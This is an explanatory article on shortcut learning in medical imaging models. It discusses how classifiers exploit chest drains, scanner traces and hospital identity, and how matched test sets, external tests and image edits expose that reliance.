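# When Models Reach Expert Answers by Non-Expert Routes in Medical Imaging

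## What it means for a diagnostic model to be right by another route

A diagnostic imaging model is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a picture of the retina, and returns a score for a disease. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) already listed expert-level results in screening for diabetic eye disease, classifying skin lesions and finding cancer spread in lymph nodes.

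A test score measures how often a model is right, but not what in the image made it right. A model's *route* is the set of cues in the input that a prediction depends on, and it may have little in common with a clinician's. For instance, a model can identify pneumonia partly from the kind of X-ray machine used, because staff bring portable machines to patients who are too ill to walk.

### How a classifier learns from labeled scans

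The program receives a scan as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. In a convolutional neural network, long the standard design for images, small grids of adjustable numbers slide across the picture and respond to local patterns such as edges. Later layers combine these responses into more complex patterns, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a probability of disease. Developers collect scans labeled "disease" or "no disease" and use an optimization procedure to set the adjustable numbers, without writing any medical rules into the network.

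The procedure goes as follows. The network scores a small batch of training scans. A loss function measures how far the scores lie from the labels; for a diseased scan, a common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to disease, so that a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61 and a probability of 0.8 costs 0.22. The program then works out, for every adjustable number *w*, how the loss *L* would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves *w* a small step the other way:

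*w* := *w* − α · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate, α, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many batches. Developers hold back some scans for choosing the settings and others for a final test, which they ideally run only once.

The loss depends only on the model's score and the label, so any pixel pattern that helps predict the label will lower it, whether the pattern is a shadow in the lung or a letter in the corner of the film. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) write in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* that learning algorithms "will use whatever signals are available".

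In a toy demonstration from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It used position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes changed places. A person would have assumed the task was about shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that. A bigger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because it usually contains the same regularities.

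### Shortcuts and confounders

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data, is not a sign of the disease, and is used by the model. Definitions differ somewhat. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails under changed conditions. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, stress that the cue has no causal relation to the task. It seems better to leave failure out of the definition and test for it, because a model that relies on a ruler in the photograph could keep working for years in a clinic that always places a ruler beside suspicious moles.

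A *confounder* is a variable, such as the scanner or the patient's age, that is associated with both the image and the diagnosis. Müller and Berens use patient sex as the confounder in one of their experiments on pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Male and female chests look different on X-ray. If effusion is more common in the men in a training set than in the women, male anatomy will predict effusion in that set, even though it is not a sign of fluid. A confounder is a fact about patients or their examination, and it leads to a shortcut only if a model uses the traces it leaves in the image.

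### What a single cue can score

Most studies in this field report accuracy as an *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Some cues are simply present or absent, and their AUC is easy to work out. Take an invented test set of 100 X-rays with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 100 without. A chest drain, the tube that lets the air out, shows in 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. A program that outputs 1 when it finds a drain and 0 otherwise has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.10. Now draw one X-ray from each group. With probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, only the diseased patient has a drain, and the program ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.60 ×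 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.42 the two scores tie, which adds 0.21. The total is 0.75, and the general formula is

AUC = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) derives it and warns that the half credit given for ties can make up a good part of the AUC. Without that credit the drain detector would score 0.54, but most statistical software reports the higher number.

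So a program that detects only a plastic tube can reach 0.75. Similar shortcuts exist in real data. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) predicted diagnoses in PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, without using the images. It used only the patient's birth year and sex and the projection (the direction in which the beam crossed the chest). The mean AUC was 0.77 for an enlarged heart, 0.72 for effusion, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia.

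Whether a test exposes such a cue depends on where its images come from. An *internal test* uses held-out images from the training hospitals, and an *external test* uses images from other hospitals. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani and Klontzas, 2024) recommends these terms in place of "validation", which it describes as ambiguous. In an internal test, drains accompany pneumothorax as often as they did in training, so the invented detector still scores 0.75. At a hospital that takes the X-ray before inserting the drain, its hit rate might fall to 0.10, which would lower its AUC to 0.5.

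External tests used to be rare. Kelly and colleagues cited a review in which only 6 percent of 516 studies had run one. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, confirmed independent external testing in 173 of 705 studies (24.5 percent), though they counted only studies that adapt large pretrained models. They also caution that a second hospital may share the first one's scanners or referral habits, so a shortcut can still work there. A fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not by itself show which cue caused it.

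### Four kinds of non-expert cue

The easiest non-expert cues to spot are marks and objects in the picture. In their review, Kelly and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. They also cite the study behind this finding as one that measured accuracy similar to that of board-certified dermatologists.

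A second group consists of traces of how the hospital acquired the image, such as the scanner, the patient's position and the projection. The scanner model helped one network detect hip fractures. People often cannot see these traces. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points to work in which networks exploited imaging cues that are not obvious to humans.

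Other cues are traces of the patient or of care. Age shows in bones and retinas. A note marking a scan "urgent" shows that a doctor was already worried. The chest drain belongs here too, because it shows that someone has already diagnosed and treated the condition, though it is also an object in the picture. The groups overlap, and practical lists tend to mix them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) has an AI system rate the internal features of a pneumothorax classifier from 0 (core evidence of disease) to 10 (clearly spurious). The instructions list drains, catheters, pacemakers, image borders, burned-in text, and portable or lying-down X-rays among the spurious cues.

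The last kind consists of real biological signs that experts do not use. Kelly and colleagues mention a model that predicted the course of breast cancer from the stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumor, although one would have expected the information to be in the cancer cells. Such a sign is not a shortcut, because it fails the second condition of the definition. The disease, or the body's response to it, produces the sign, so there is reason to expect it wherever the disease occurs, whatever the hospital's habits, though this still needs testing. Counting every departure from expert practice as an error would also rule out discoveries, and Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance.

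In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out that age and sex can be legitimate evidence, since breast cancer is more common in women, and that ignoring them may make a model clinically worse. In their skin dataset, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, as doctors would expect. But using age does harm when it leads the model to miss acne in a fifty-year-old.

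### Correlation, encoding and reliance

Writers often fail to distinguish three claims about a cue: that it correlates with the label in the data, that the model encodes it, and that the model relies on it.

A correlation between a cue and a disease is a property of the dataset. It can be checked without a model by counting how often the cue occurs with and without the disease. In PAPILA, a set of retinal photographs for glaucoma research, the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, so age predicts glaucoma in that set more strongly than it should.

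A model *encodes* a variable if the variable can be read from its internal features. Researchers usually test this with a probe. They freeze the model, train a small second classifier on its features to predict the variable, and check whether the classifier beats chance on new images. Brown and colleagues did this with a network trained only to detect effusion. Their probe estimated patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age, so the network encoded some information about age. A network trained specifically to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years.

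A model *relies* on a variable if changing the variable changes the prediction. Probing cannot establish reliance. Phuntsho and colleagues describe stronger evidence, which comes from manipulating the cue directly, breaking its link with the label, or imaging the same tissue under different conditions, for instance by digitizing one pathology slide on two scanners. If the diagnosis changes with the scanner, the change cannot be due to the tissue, which is the same in both images.

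A further experiment by Brown and colleagues showed that a network can encode age while hardly relying on it. They trained some networks on data in which age and effusion were strongly linked and others on data in which they had removed the link, then compared networks that encoded age about equally well. Performance differed by an average of 47 percent per decade of patient age in the networks trained on linked data, and by 1.6 percent in the others.

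*Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026) reports the same disconnect in six current foundation models, large networks pretrained on many images for reuse in other tasks. Sharma removed the directions that carry age and sex from each model's features, retrained a simple disease classifier on the remainder, and measured the loss in AUC. On the retinal dataset PAPILA, the general-purpose model DINOv2 encoded much less age information than the retinal model RETFound (age explained 34 percent of the variance, against 65 percent for RETFound) but lost more AUC (0.090 against 0.057). On a second retinal dataset, DINOv2 lost the least of the three models tested. These figures describe the small classifiers Sharma trained on the models' features, not finished products. Neither Sharma nor Brown and colleagues compared their models' accuracy with that of clinicians.

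Even if a model is shown to rely on age, it may not be using a shortcut. Glaucoma and aging both alter the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so erasing age from the model's features may also erase information about the disease. Sharma tests for this overlap by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where numbers allow, the same sex. Age no longer predicts the diagnosis within these pairs, so erasing it should hurt performance only if doing so also removes information about the disease. In all 12 combinations of model and task, the loss from erasure shrank below about 0.005 AUC, the smallest the test can detect, which suggests the models used age as a shortcut. However, PAPILA yielded only 79 pairs, and the test could have missed a small overlap.

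### The expert's route, and why accuracy does not reveal it

A radiologist who suspects pneumothorax looks for the fine line of the lung's edge with no lung markings beyond it, notes the side and the size, and reads the film knowing why a colleague ordered it. Projection matters as well, because the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front. A dermatologist examining a mole considers its symmetry, border and colors, its place on the body, and whether it has changed. In both specialties the route runs through findings that have names and locations, which the doctor then weighs against the patient's circumstances. (A concept bottleneck model, which computes the diagnosis from predicted findings alone, imitates part of this.)

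Experts also use age and projection, but a clinician who knows that a patient is 75 can still see that the optic disc is healthy. Sharma compared the ten healthy PAPILA eyes that a RETFound-based classifier scored highest for glaucoma with the ten it scored lowest. The high-scoring group was 15 years older, yet an ophthalmologist who knew neither ages nor scores estimated similar cup-to-disc ratios, the sign an eye doctor would check first, in both groups. The sample is tiny, but the classifier's scores evidently rose with age while the ratio stayed about the same.

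Two readers with the same AUC can therefore be wrong about different patients. The hypothetical drain detector does well on treated patients but misses untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most. Sourget and colleagues tested for this sort of gap by covering parts of chest X-rays. Networks trained and tested on images with a box covering the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Some of that performance may be legitimate, since fluid can collect outside the masked area. But networks trained on whole images did better when shown everything except the lungs than when shown the lungs alone, which is harder to explain as legitimate.

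Their glaucoma networks showed the opposite pattern. AUC was 0.58 or lower when the optic disc was hidden and reached 0.78 when only the disc was visible. On full images, these networks scored just 0.68. The study measured these figures against the datasets' labels and did not establish clinician-level accuracy for either task. On this evidence, though, the weaker-scoring networks were the ones that relied on the part of the image a specialist would examine.

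## Testing the same model at other hospitals and on matched patients

Covering the lungs with a box creates an image that no hospital would produce. A less artificial test keeps the model and the images unaltered and changes only which patients are included. Suppose a cue accompanies the disease in one set of patients but not in another. A model that relies on the cue will do worse on the second set, while a model that responds to the disease itself should do about equally well on both. But two sets of patients nearly always differ in several ways, so something other than the cue may have lowered the score.

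### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether chest X-ray networks would work at hospitals whose X-rays were not used to train them. They knew of no earlier study that had tried this in radiology. They gathered 158,323 frontal X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana. Their networks copied the design of CheXNet, a 2017 model described in its paper's title as "radiologist-level" at detecting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues did not compare their networks with radiologists, so clinician-level accuracy is an assumption carried over from the CheXNet paper.

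They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept a fifth of the patients for testing. The Indiana images served only as an external test. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (internal) | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 (internal) | 0.862 | 0.756 |
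| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 (internal) | 0.815 |

External performance was significantly lower than internal performance in three of five comparisons: the NIH network at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network at NIH, and the joint network in Indiana. The two single-hospital networks showed no significant loss in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that they generalize, because the Indiana set contained only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95 percent confidence interval for the NIH network there ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

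A shortcut is only one possible reason for such a fall. The three sources defined pneumonia differently and drew on different kinds of patients, and these differences could lower the accuracy of a network that used no shortcut. In Indiana, curators assigned labels by hand from the radiologists' reports. NIH used a program to parse the reports. Mount Sinai also used a program, which counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients, whereas all the Indiana images came from outpatients.

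Accuracy can also rise at a new site. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022) tested CheXNet on two outside patient groups and, unusually, compared it with human readers on the same images. For suspicious lung nodules, its AUC was higher than in the original publication and tended to be higher than that of the readers' consensus. For pneumonia, the network's "infiltration" score was the most promising of its outputs on X-rays of patients lying down but underperformed on upright X-rays. The suggested explanation is that the training labels often applied "infiltration" to collapsed lung tissue and effusions. If so, the fault was in the labels and would have hurt performance however the network reached its answers.

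### What the hospital alone is worth

Zech and colleagues therefore looked for more direct evidence that their networks exploited the hospital. They began by training a separate network to name the source of an X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95 percent), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98 percent) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6 percent). Part of the explanation was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, which looked different at each site. But the network did not need the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 squares in the average image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. (Pathology networks can pick up similar hospital signatures from tissue slides.)

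Recognizing the hospital helps only if the hospital predicts the disease, and in these data it did. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of NIH images. The image counts are enough to work out what this difference is worth. Take a program that ignores the lungs and outputs 1 for every Mount Sinai X-ray and 0 for every NIH X-ray. Mount Sinai had 14,515 images with pneumonia and 27,881 without, and NIH had 1,353 with and 110,767 without, so

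hit rate = 14,515 / (14,515 + 1,353) = 0.915

false alarm rate = 27,881 / (27,881 + 110,767) = 0.201

AUC = (0.915 + 1 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for the same rule, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.855 to 0.866. Their figure is slightly higher because they scored only the test images. Their published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 36 percent of the Mount Sinai test images showed pneumonia, a little more than in the full set. By either figure, the rule uses no information from the lungs yet outscored both single-hospital networks on their own internal tests.

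The same arithmetic helps explain the joint network's impressive 0.931. Draw one image with pneumonia and one without from the pooled set. In 73 percent of such pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Both images come from Mount Sinai in 18 percent of pairs and from NIH in 7 percent, and in the remaining 2 percent the image with pneumonia is the one from NIH. Now imagine a network that always ranks Mount Sinai images above NIH images and that, within each hospital, does exactly as well as the joint network did (0.805 and 0.733). Its AUC would be

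0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

This is almost the published figure. A perfect reader would also rank the 73 percent correctly, so the match does not prove that the network sorted images by hospital. But the network ranked only about 80 percent of pairs correctly within Mount Sinai, so it would be surprising if it did this well on the mixed pairs by judging lungs alone.

### Varying the pneumonia rate on purpose

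The best evidence in the study comes from an experiment that used the same hospitals throughout and changed only how strongly each one predicted pneumonia. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. They varied how the cases were split between the hospitals, made the rate equal for men and women, and trained a new network on each group. In the table below, the AUC of the hospital-only rule is calculated from the formula above, and the other AUCs are the published values.

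| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only rule | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the internal AUC rose but the AUC in Indiana did not. Differences in labeling between the hospitals cannot easily explain this, since the same labeling programs supplied the cases in every group. It is less certain that the skewed networks became worse in Indiana. Their AUCs there were lower than the balanced network's, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap with its interval.

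Training and testing at a single hospital would not have removed the problem. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8 percent). The researchers discovered why the task was so easy only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues add that a model might learn to associate portable machines or chest tubes with disease. That shortcut could also work at other hospitals, so an external test might not reveal it.

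### Matching patients with and without a hip fracture

Researchers can also test a model at the original hospital by choosing the healthy patients more carefully. In a *matched test set*, diseased and healthy cases have similar values of the confounders, like the pairs of similar age that Sharma used. A model that detects the fracture itself should keep its AUC on this set.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in the Mount Sinai system. Three percent of the X-rays showed a fracture. Each image came with five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

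They first tested which of these facts a network could predict from the image. It did better than chance on all 19, and on fracture. The AUC was highest for scanner model, at 1.00, followed by manufacturer at 0.98. Even the priority of the order was predictable, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.78 for fracture. Most of the recorded facts were also associated with fracture, so a network that detected them could use them to predict it. A statistical model using only the hospital process variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image features did not improve it.

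The researchers kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and used four different methods to choose about the same number of control images without a fracture. For the matched sets, they scored how much each fracture case differed from every possible control on the chosen variables, then repeatedly took the closest control still available. They used the same fracture network throughout.

| How the researchers chose the controls | AUC for fracture |
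|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 (95% CI 0.46 to 0.58) |

On the fully matched set, the network performed no better than chance. Badgeley and colleagues concluded that it had been predicting fractures indirectly, through the patient and hospital variables. If they had matched only on age and sex, as studies that use matching tend to do, they would have seen a drop of 0.01 and might have concluded that the model was sound. Matching removes only the influence of variables that researchers recorded and thought to include.

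The network that fell to 0.52 was unusually likely to fail. The researchers took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and condensed its 2,048 image features to ten numbers, the directions in which the X-rays varied most. They then fitted a simple classifier to those numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten, so the classifier had much information about equipment and perhaps very little about thin cracks in bone. Training included only 572 fracture images, all shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. A program assigned the labels from the radiologists' notes, and some of the labeled fractures may not have been visible on every image. The researchers accepted these compromises to compare many models quickly, and they did not claim or measure clinician-level accuracy.

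The controls may also have become harder to classify. The average patient was 61 in the ordinary test set and 74 in the fully matched set, and the share who had recently fallen rose from 19 to 40 percent. A fracture may be harder to rule out on an X-ray of a frail 74-year-old who has fallen than on one of a younger patient with a sore hip. This could explain some of the loss in performance, but it is unlikely to explain a drop to chance in a network that was really detecting fractures.

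Badgeley and colleagues also simulated how such a model would affect a doctor's judgment. The simulated doctor combined the network's score with the patient's age, symptoms and other details as though the score were independent evidence. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the image features and the patient data together. The simulated doctor did slightly worse because it counted some of the evidence twice, since the network's score already reflected the patient's age. It still did better than with the patient data alone (0.79).

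### A hip fracture model that passed

The team then used the same matching procedure to test a second model, which Gale and colleagues had described in 2017 with an AUC of 0.994. Its AUC was 0.99 with random controls and stayed at 0.99 with fully matched ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.0). Gale and colleagues had compared the model with human readers and called its performance radiologist-level.

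The two models differed in many ways. Gale and colleagues had about twice as many training images, and 12 percent of them showed fractures. All the images came from emergency patients in Adelaide, Australia, which made the hospital process more uniform, and people had checked some of the labels. One network located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, and a second examined the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Cropping removed the edges of the film, where markers and other traces of the hospital tend to lie, and the higher resolution preserved fine detail. Badgeley and colleagues suggest both as reasons for the contrast, but with so many differences, the comparison cannot show which mattered.

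The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, which weakens the matched test. A model can pass such a test because the variable it exploits is missing from the records, as the Mount Sinai result for age and sex shows. However, this is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.99. At Mount Sinai, where the hospital process was closely tied to fracture, all the recorded variables and the image features together reached an AUC of only 0.91. A shortcut could produce 0.99 in Adelaide only if some unrecorded feature of the emergency department identified fractures almost perfectly.

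Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that the model detected 98.1 percent of fractures overall but 90.0 percent of subtle ones and 91.1 percent of those in the neck of the femur. A human reader would also find subtle fractures harder, so this difference is weak evidence about the model's route. It does show that a high average can hide lower detection rates for some types of fracture.

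### Chest drains and pneumothorax

The same paper contains the best-known case of a model doing worse on one group of patients because of a suspected shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the mistakes of a public copy of CheXNet, trained on the NIH chest X-rays. The radiologist noticed that an unusual number of the pneumothorax cases the network had missed showed no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80 percent of them.

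The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, close to the published value for this kind of network. It was 0.940 for cases with a drain and 0.770 for cases without one, so the network, like the hypothetical drain detector, did worse on untreated patients. The study did not test human readers on these images. Any reputation the model had for clinician-level performance came from the original CheXNet paper's claim about pneumonia.

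Drains may not explain the whole gap of 0.17. The authors note that small, untreated pneumothoraces are subtle and that radiologists often miss them, so cases without drains may be harder.

The labels are the other problem. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked a sample of the NIH labels by eye. Of the images labeled as pneumothorax that had no drain, only 60 percent actually showed one. The later paper mentions no correction of these labels before scoring. If the 40 percent of false cases score like other patients without pneumothorax, a network with a true AUC of 0.95 would appear to have one of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, which is the published number. But this assumption is too generous to the network, because at a threshold that cleared half of the patients without pneumothorax, it would let the network flag at most 80 percent of the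 cases without drains, and the network flagged 85 percent. Bad labels probably explain part of the gap, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

Other studies have also tried to make subgroups more comparable. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) examined a mammography model and accounted for the overlap between breast density, race, age and imaging findings. Architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance of the breast tissue, still raised the risk of a miss, while density and race had no significant association with misses. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead draws the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group before testing. Neither approach can correct for unrecorded differences in difficulty.

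### Separating the drain from the difficulty

Size is the obvious thing to hold constant for pneumothorax. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) assembled 3,062 X-rays of patients lying down at a Munich hospital, and annotators recorded the size of each pneumothorax and any chest tube. Tubes were present in 75 percent of patients with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13 percent of those without a pneumothorax. Pneumothorax sizes were similar with and without tubes, with about 40 percent in each group smaller than one centimeter.

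One of their prototypes, trained on the NIH images, had an AUC of 0.767 for cases with a tube and 0.601 for cases without. The pneumothoraces were similar in size in both groups, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. Unlike Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the team also controlled which healthy patients it used for comparison. When only the pneumothorax patients had tubes, the prototype's AUC was as high as 0.856, but when only the healthy patients had them, it could not tell the groups apart, even when the pneumothorax was large. Tubes also strongly biased CheXNet. The researchers did not compare any of these models with radiologists.

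CheXNet's overall AUC was also lower in Munich than in its original publication, where it was 0.889 for pneumothorax. Rueckel and colleagues attribute this mainly to harder images, since patients lying down are sicker and portable machines produce poorer pictures. They also attribute it to the many tubes in patients without a pneumothorax. An external test alone could not have separated these causes, but comparing images with and without tubes showed that at least some of the models' accuracy depended on the tubes.

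Networks can detect a pneumothorax when the image shows no drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023) reports two systems built only from images without drains, and both reached AUCs above 0.94. The images and training methods differed from those in Munich, so the AUCs are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to argue that cases without drains are too difficult for a network.

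Later work has repeated the drain finding on other data. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) saw the same pattern in the NIH images and in CheXpert, another large public collection, and released their drain annotations. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that their model gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Treated cases being easier to recognize would not explain the higher scores in patients without a pneumothorax.

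### Drains and scanners in newer models

Many of these results come from older networks. Newer models learn from far more images, often together with the radiologists' written reports. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested whether this helps. They trained a small classifier on the features of each of two unchanged foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. For comparison, they retrained an entire DenseNet, the older type of network behind CheXNet. In the training images, 75 percent of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain, and 75 percent of those without pneumothorax had none. They then scored the models separately on images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis and on images where it did not.

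| Model and dataset | AUC when drains agree with the diagnosis | AUC when drains conflict with it |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 |

An AUC of 0.226 means the older network ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one about three times out of four. The foundation models did better, but on the conflicting images they were not far above chance. Kina and Petersen skewed the training data deliberately, but the skew was no more extreme than the one Rueckel and colleagues found among their patients in Munich.

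Averaging over ten training runs makes the results more reliable, but each dataset supplied only 100 test images. The drain labels for CheXpert came from another network that was only moderately accurate (AUC 0.84), and the researchers kept only the images on which it was most confident. This probably favored conspicuous drains, which are the easiest to exploit. The researchers did not compare the model with clinicians.

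*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six published models whose training data no one had deliberately skewed. CLIP-type models learn to match images with their accompanying text. To obtain a diagnosis, the researchers compared each X-ray with one short phrase naming the disease and another stating that there were no findings. They scored the models on NIH images twice, once with only drained pneumothorax cases and once with only undrained ones. Five of the six did better on the drained cases, by 0.09 to 0.30 in adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had performed no better than chance on pneumothorax in another dataset, so it had little accuracy to lose. This comparison, like the one from 2020, does not rule out that undrained cases are harder to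 diagnose.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze the model's image network and trained 17 simple classifiers on its features at successive depths. The last classifier's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.839 on the NIH test images, 0.840 in the group with drains and 0.812 in the group without.

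The gaps of 0.028 and 0.17 probably measure different things, so the smaller one may not be an improvement. In the MedCLIP study, the drain group also included 10,494 X-rays without pneumothorax. If the researchers calculated the AUC within each group, as their counts suggest, detecting a drain could not have helped the network identify pneumothorax in the drain group, because every patient there had a drain. A network could therefore rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap. The conflicting images used by Kina and Petersen would be a better test of that reliance.

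Pedersen and colleagues suspect a shortcut mainly because the classifiers' confidence curves for images with and without drains stayed together through the early layers and separated near the end of the network. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had found the same late separation for small, localized objects. However, confidence here means the score's distance from 0.5 in either direction, so the curves do not show whether a drain moved a given score toward pneumothorax or away from it.

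Their results for PadChest, the Spanish collection, suggest a scanner shortcut like the one Zech and colleagues had described. For pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.875 on all test images but only 0.801 on images from Philips machines and 0.852 on images from the other manufacturer. Because the overall AUC was higher than both of these, differences between the scanners were probably contributing to it. Philips machines produced 78 of the 82 test images with pneumothorax but only about half of the remaining images. By the formula for a yes-or-no cue, a rule based only on the manufacturer would have an AUC of 0.73. The estimate for the other manufacturer is very uncertain, though, because it rests on just four pneumothorax cases. For an enlarged heart, where cases were plentiful and evenly divided between the scanners, the AUC was 0.905 and the confidence curves showed no sign of a shortcut.

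The researchers did not compare MedCLIP with clinicians, and they advise caution about the drain results because of the labels. An automatic detector labeled drains in the X-rays without pneumothorax and reported one in 46 percent of them. When the researchers checked five images themselves, they found clearly visible drains in three that the detector had marked as drain-free.

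## Changing the image to see what the prediction depends on

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to edit the image. A researcher alters a single cue in an X-ray, such as the letter in the corner, and runs the model on both versions. The patient, the disease and the scanner stay the same, so only the edit can have changed the score. This removes most of the doubt left by comparisons between groups of patients, such as those with and without a chest drain, who may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

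An edit may change more than the intended cue. Pasting a new letter into an X-ray also leaves a seam and covers whatever was underneath, and either may affect the network's score. Researchers therefore make control edits, which disturb the image in a similar way but leave the cue unchanged. For example, they might paste in a patch of the same size from elsewhere in the image. If a thousand random patches barely move the score and the letter moves it a lot, the score depends on the letter itself, not just on the image having been altered.

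Researchers have also made more drastic edits, such as blurring whole mammograms to compare networks with radiologists. In tests of vision-language models, they have replaced the image a question was about with a different one. These models take images and text as input and answer in text.

### COVID-19 models built from two sources

In 2020 many teams reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their images of other patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes this as close to the worst possible confounding. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even the typeface of a label, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Training a network to ignore the source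 of an image can't help, because it would then have to ignore the diagnosis too.

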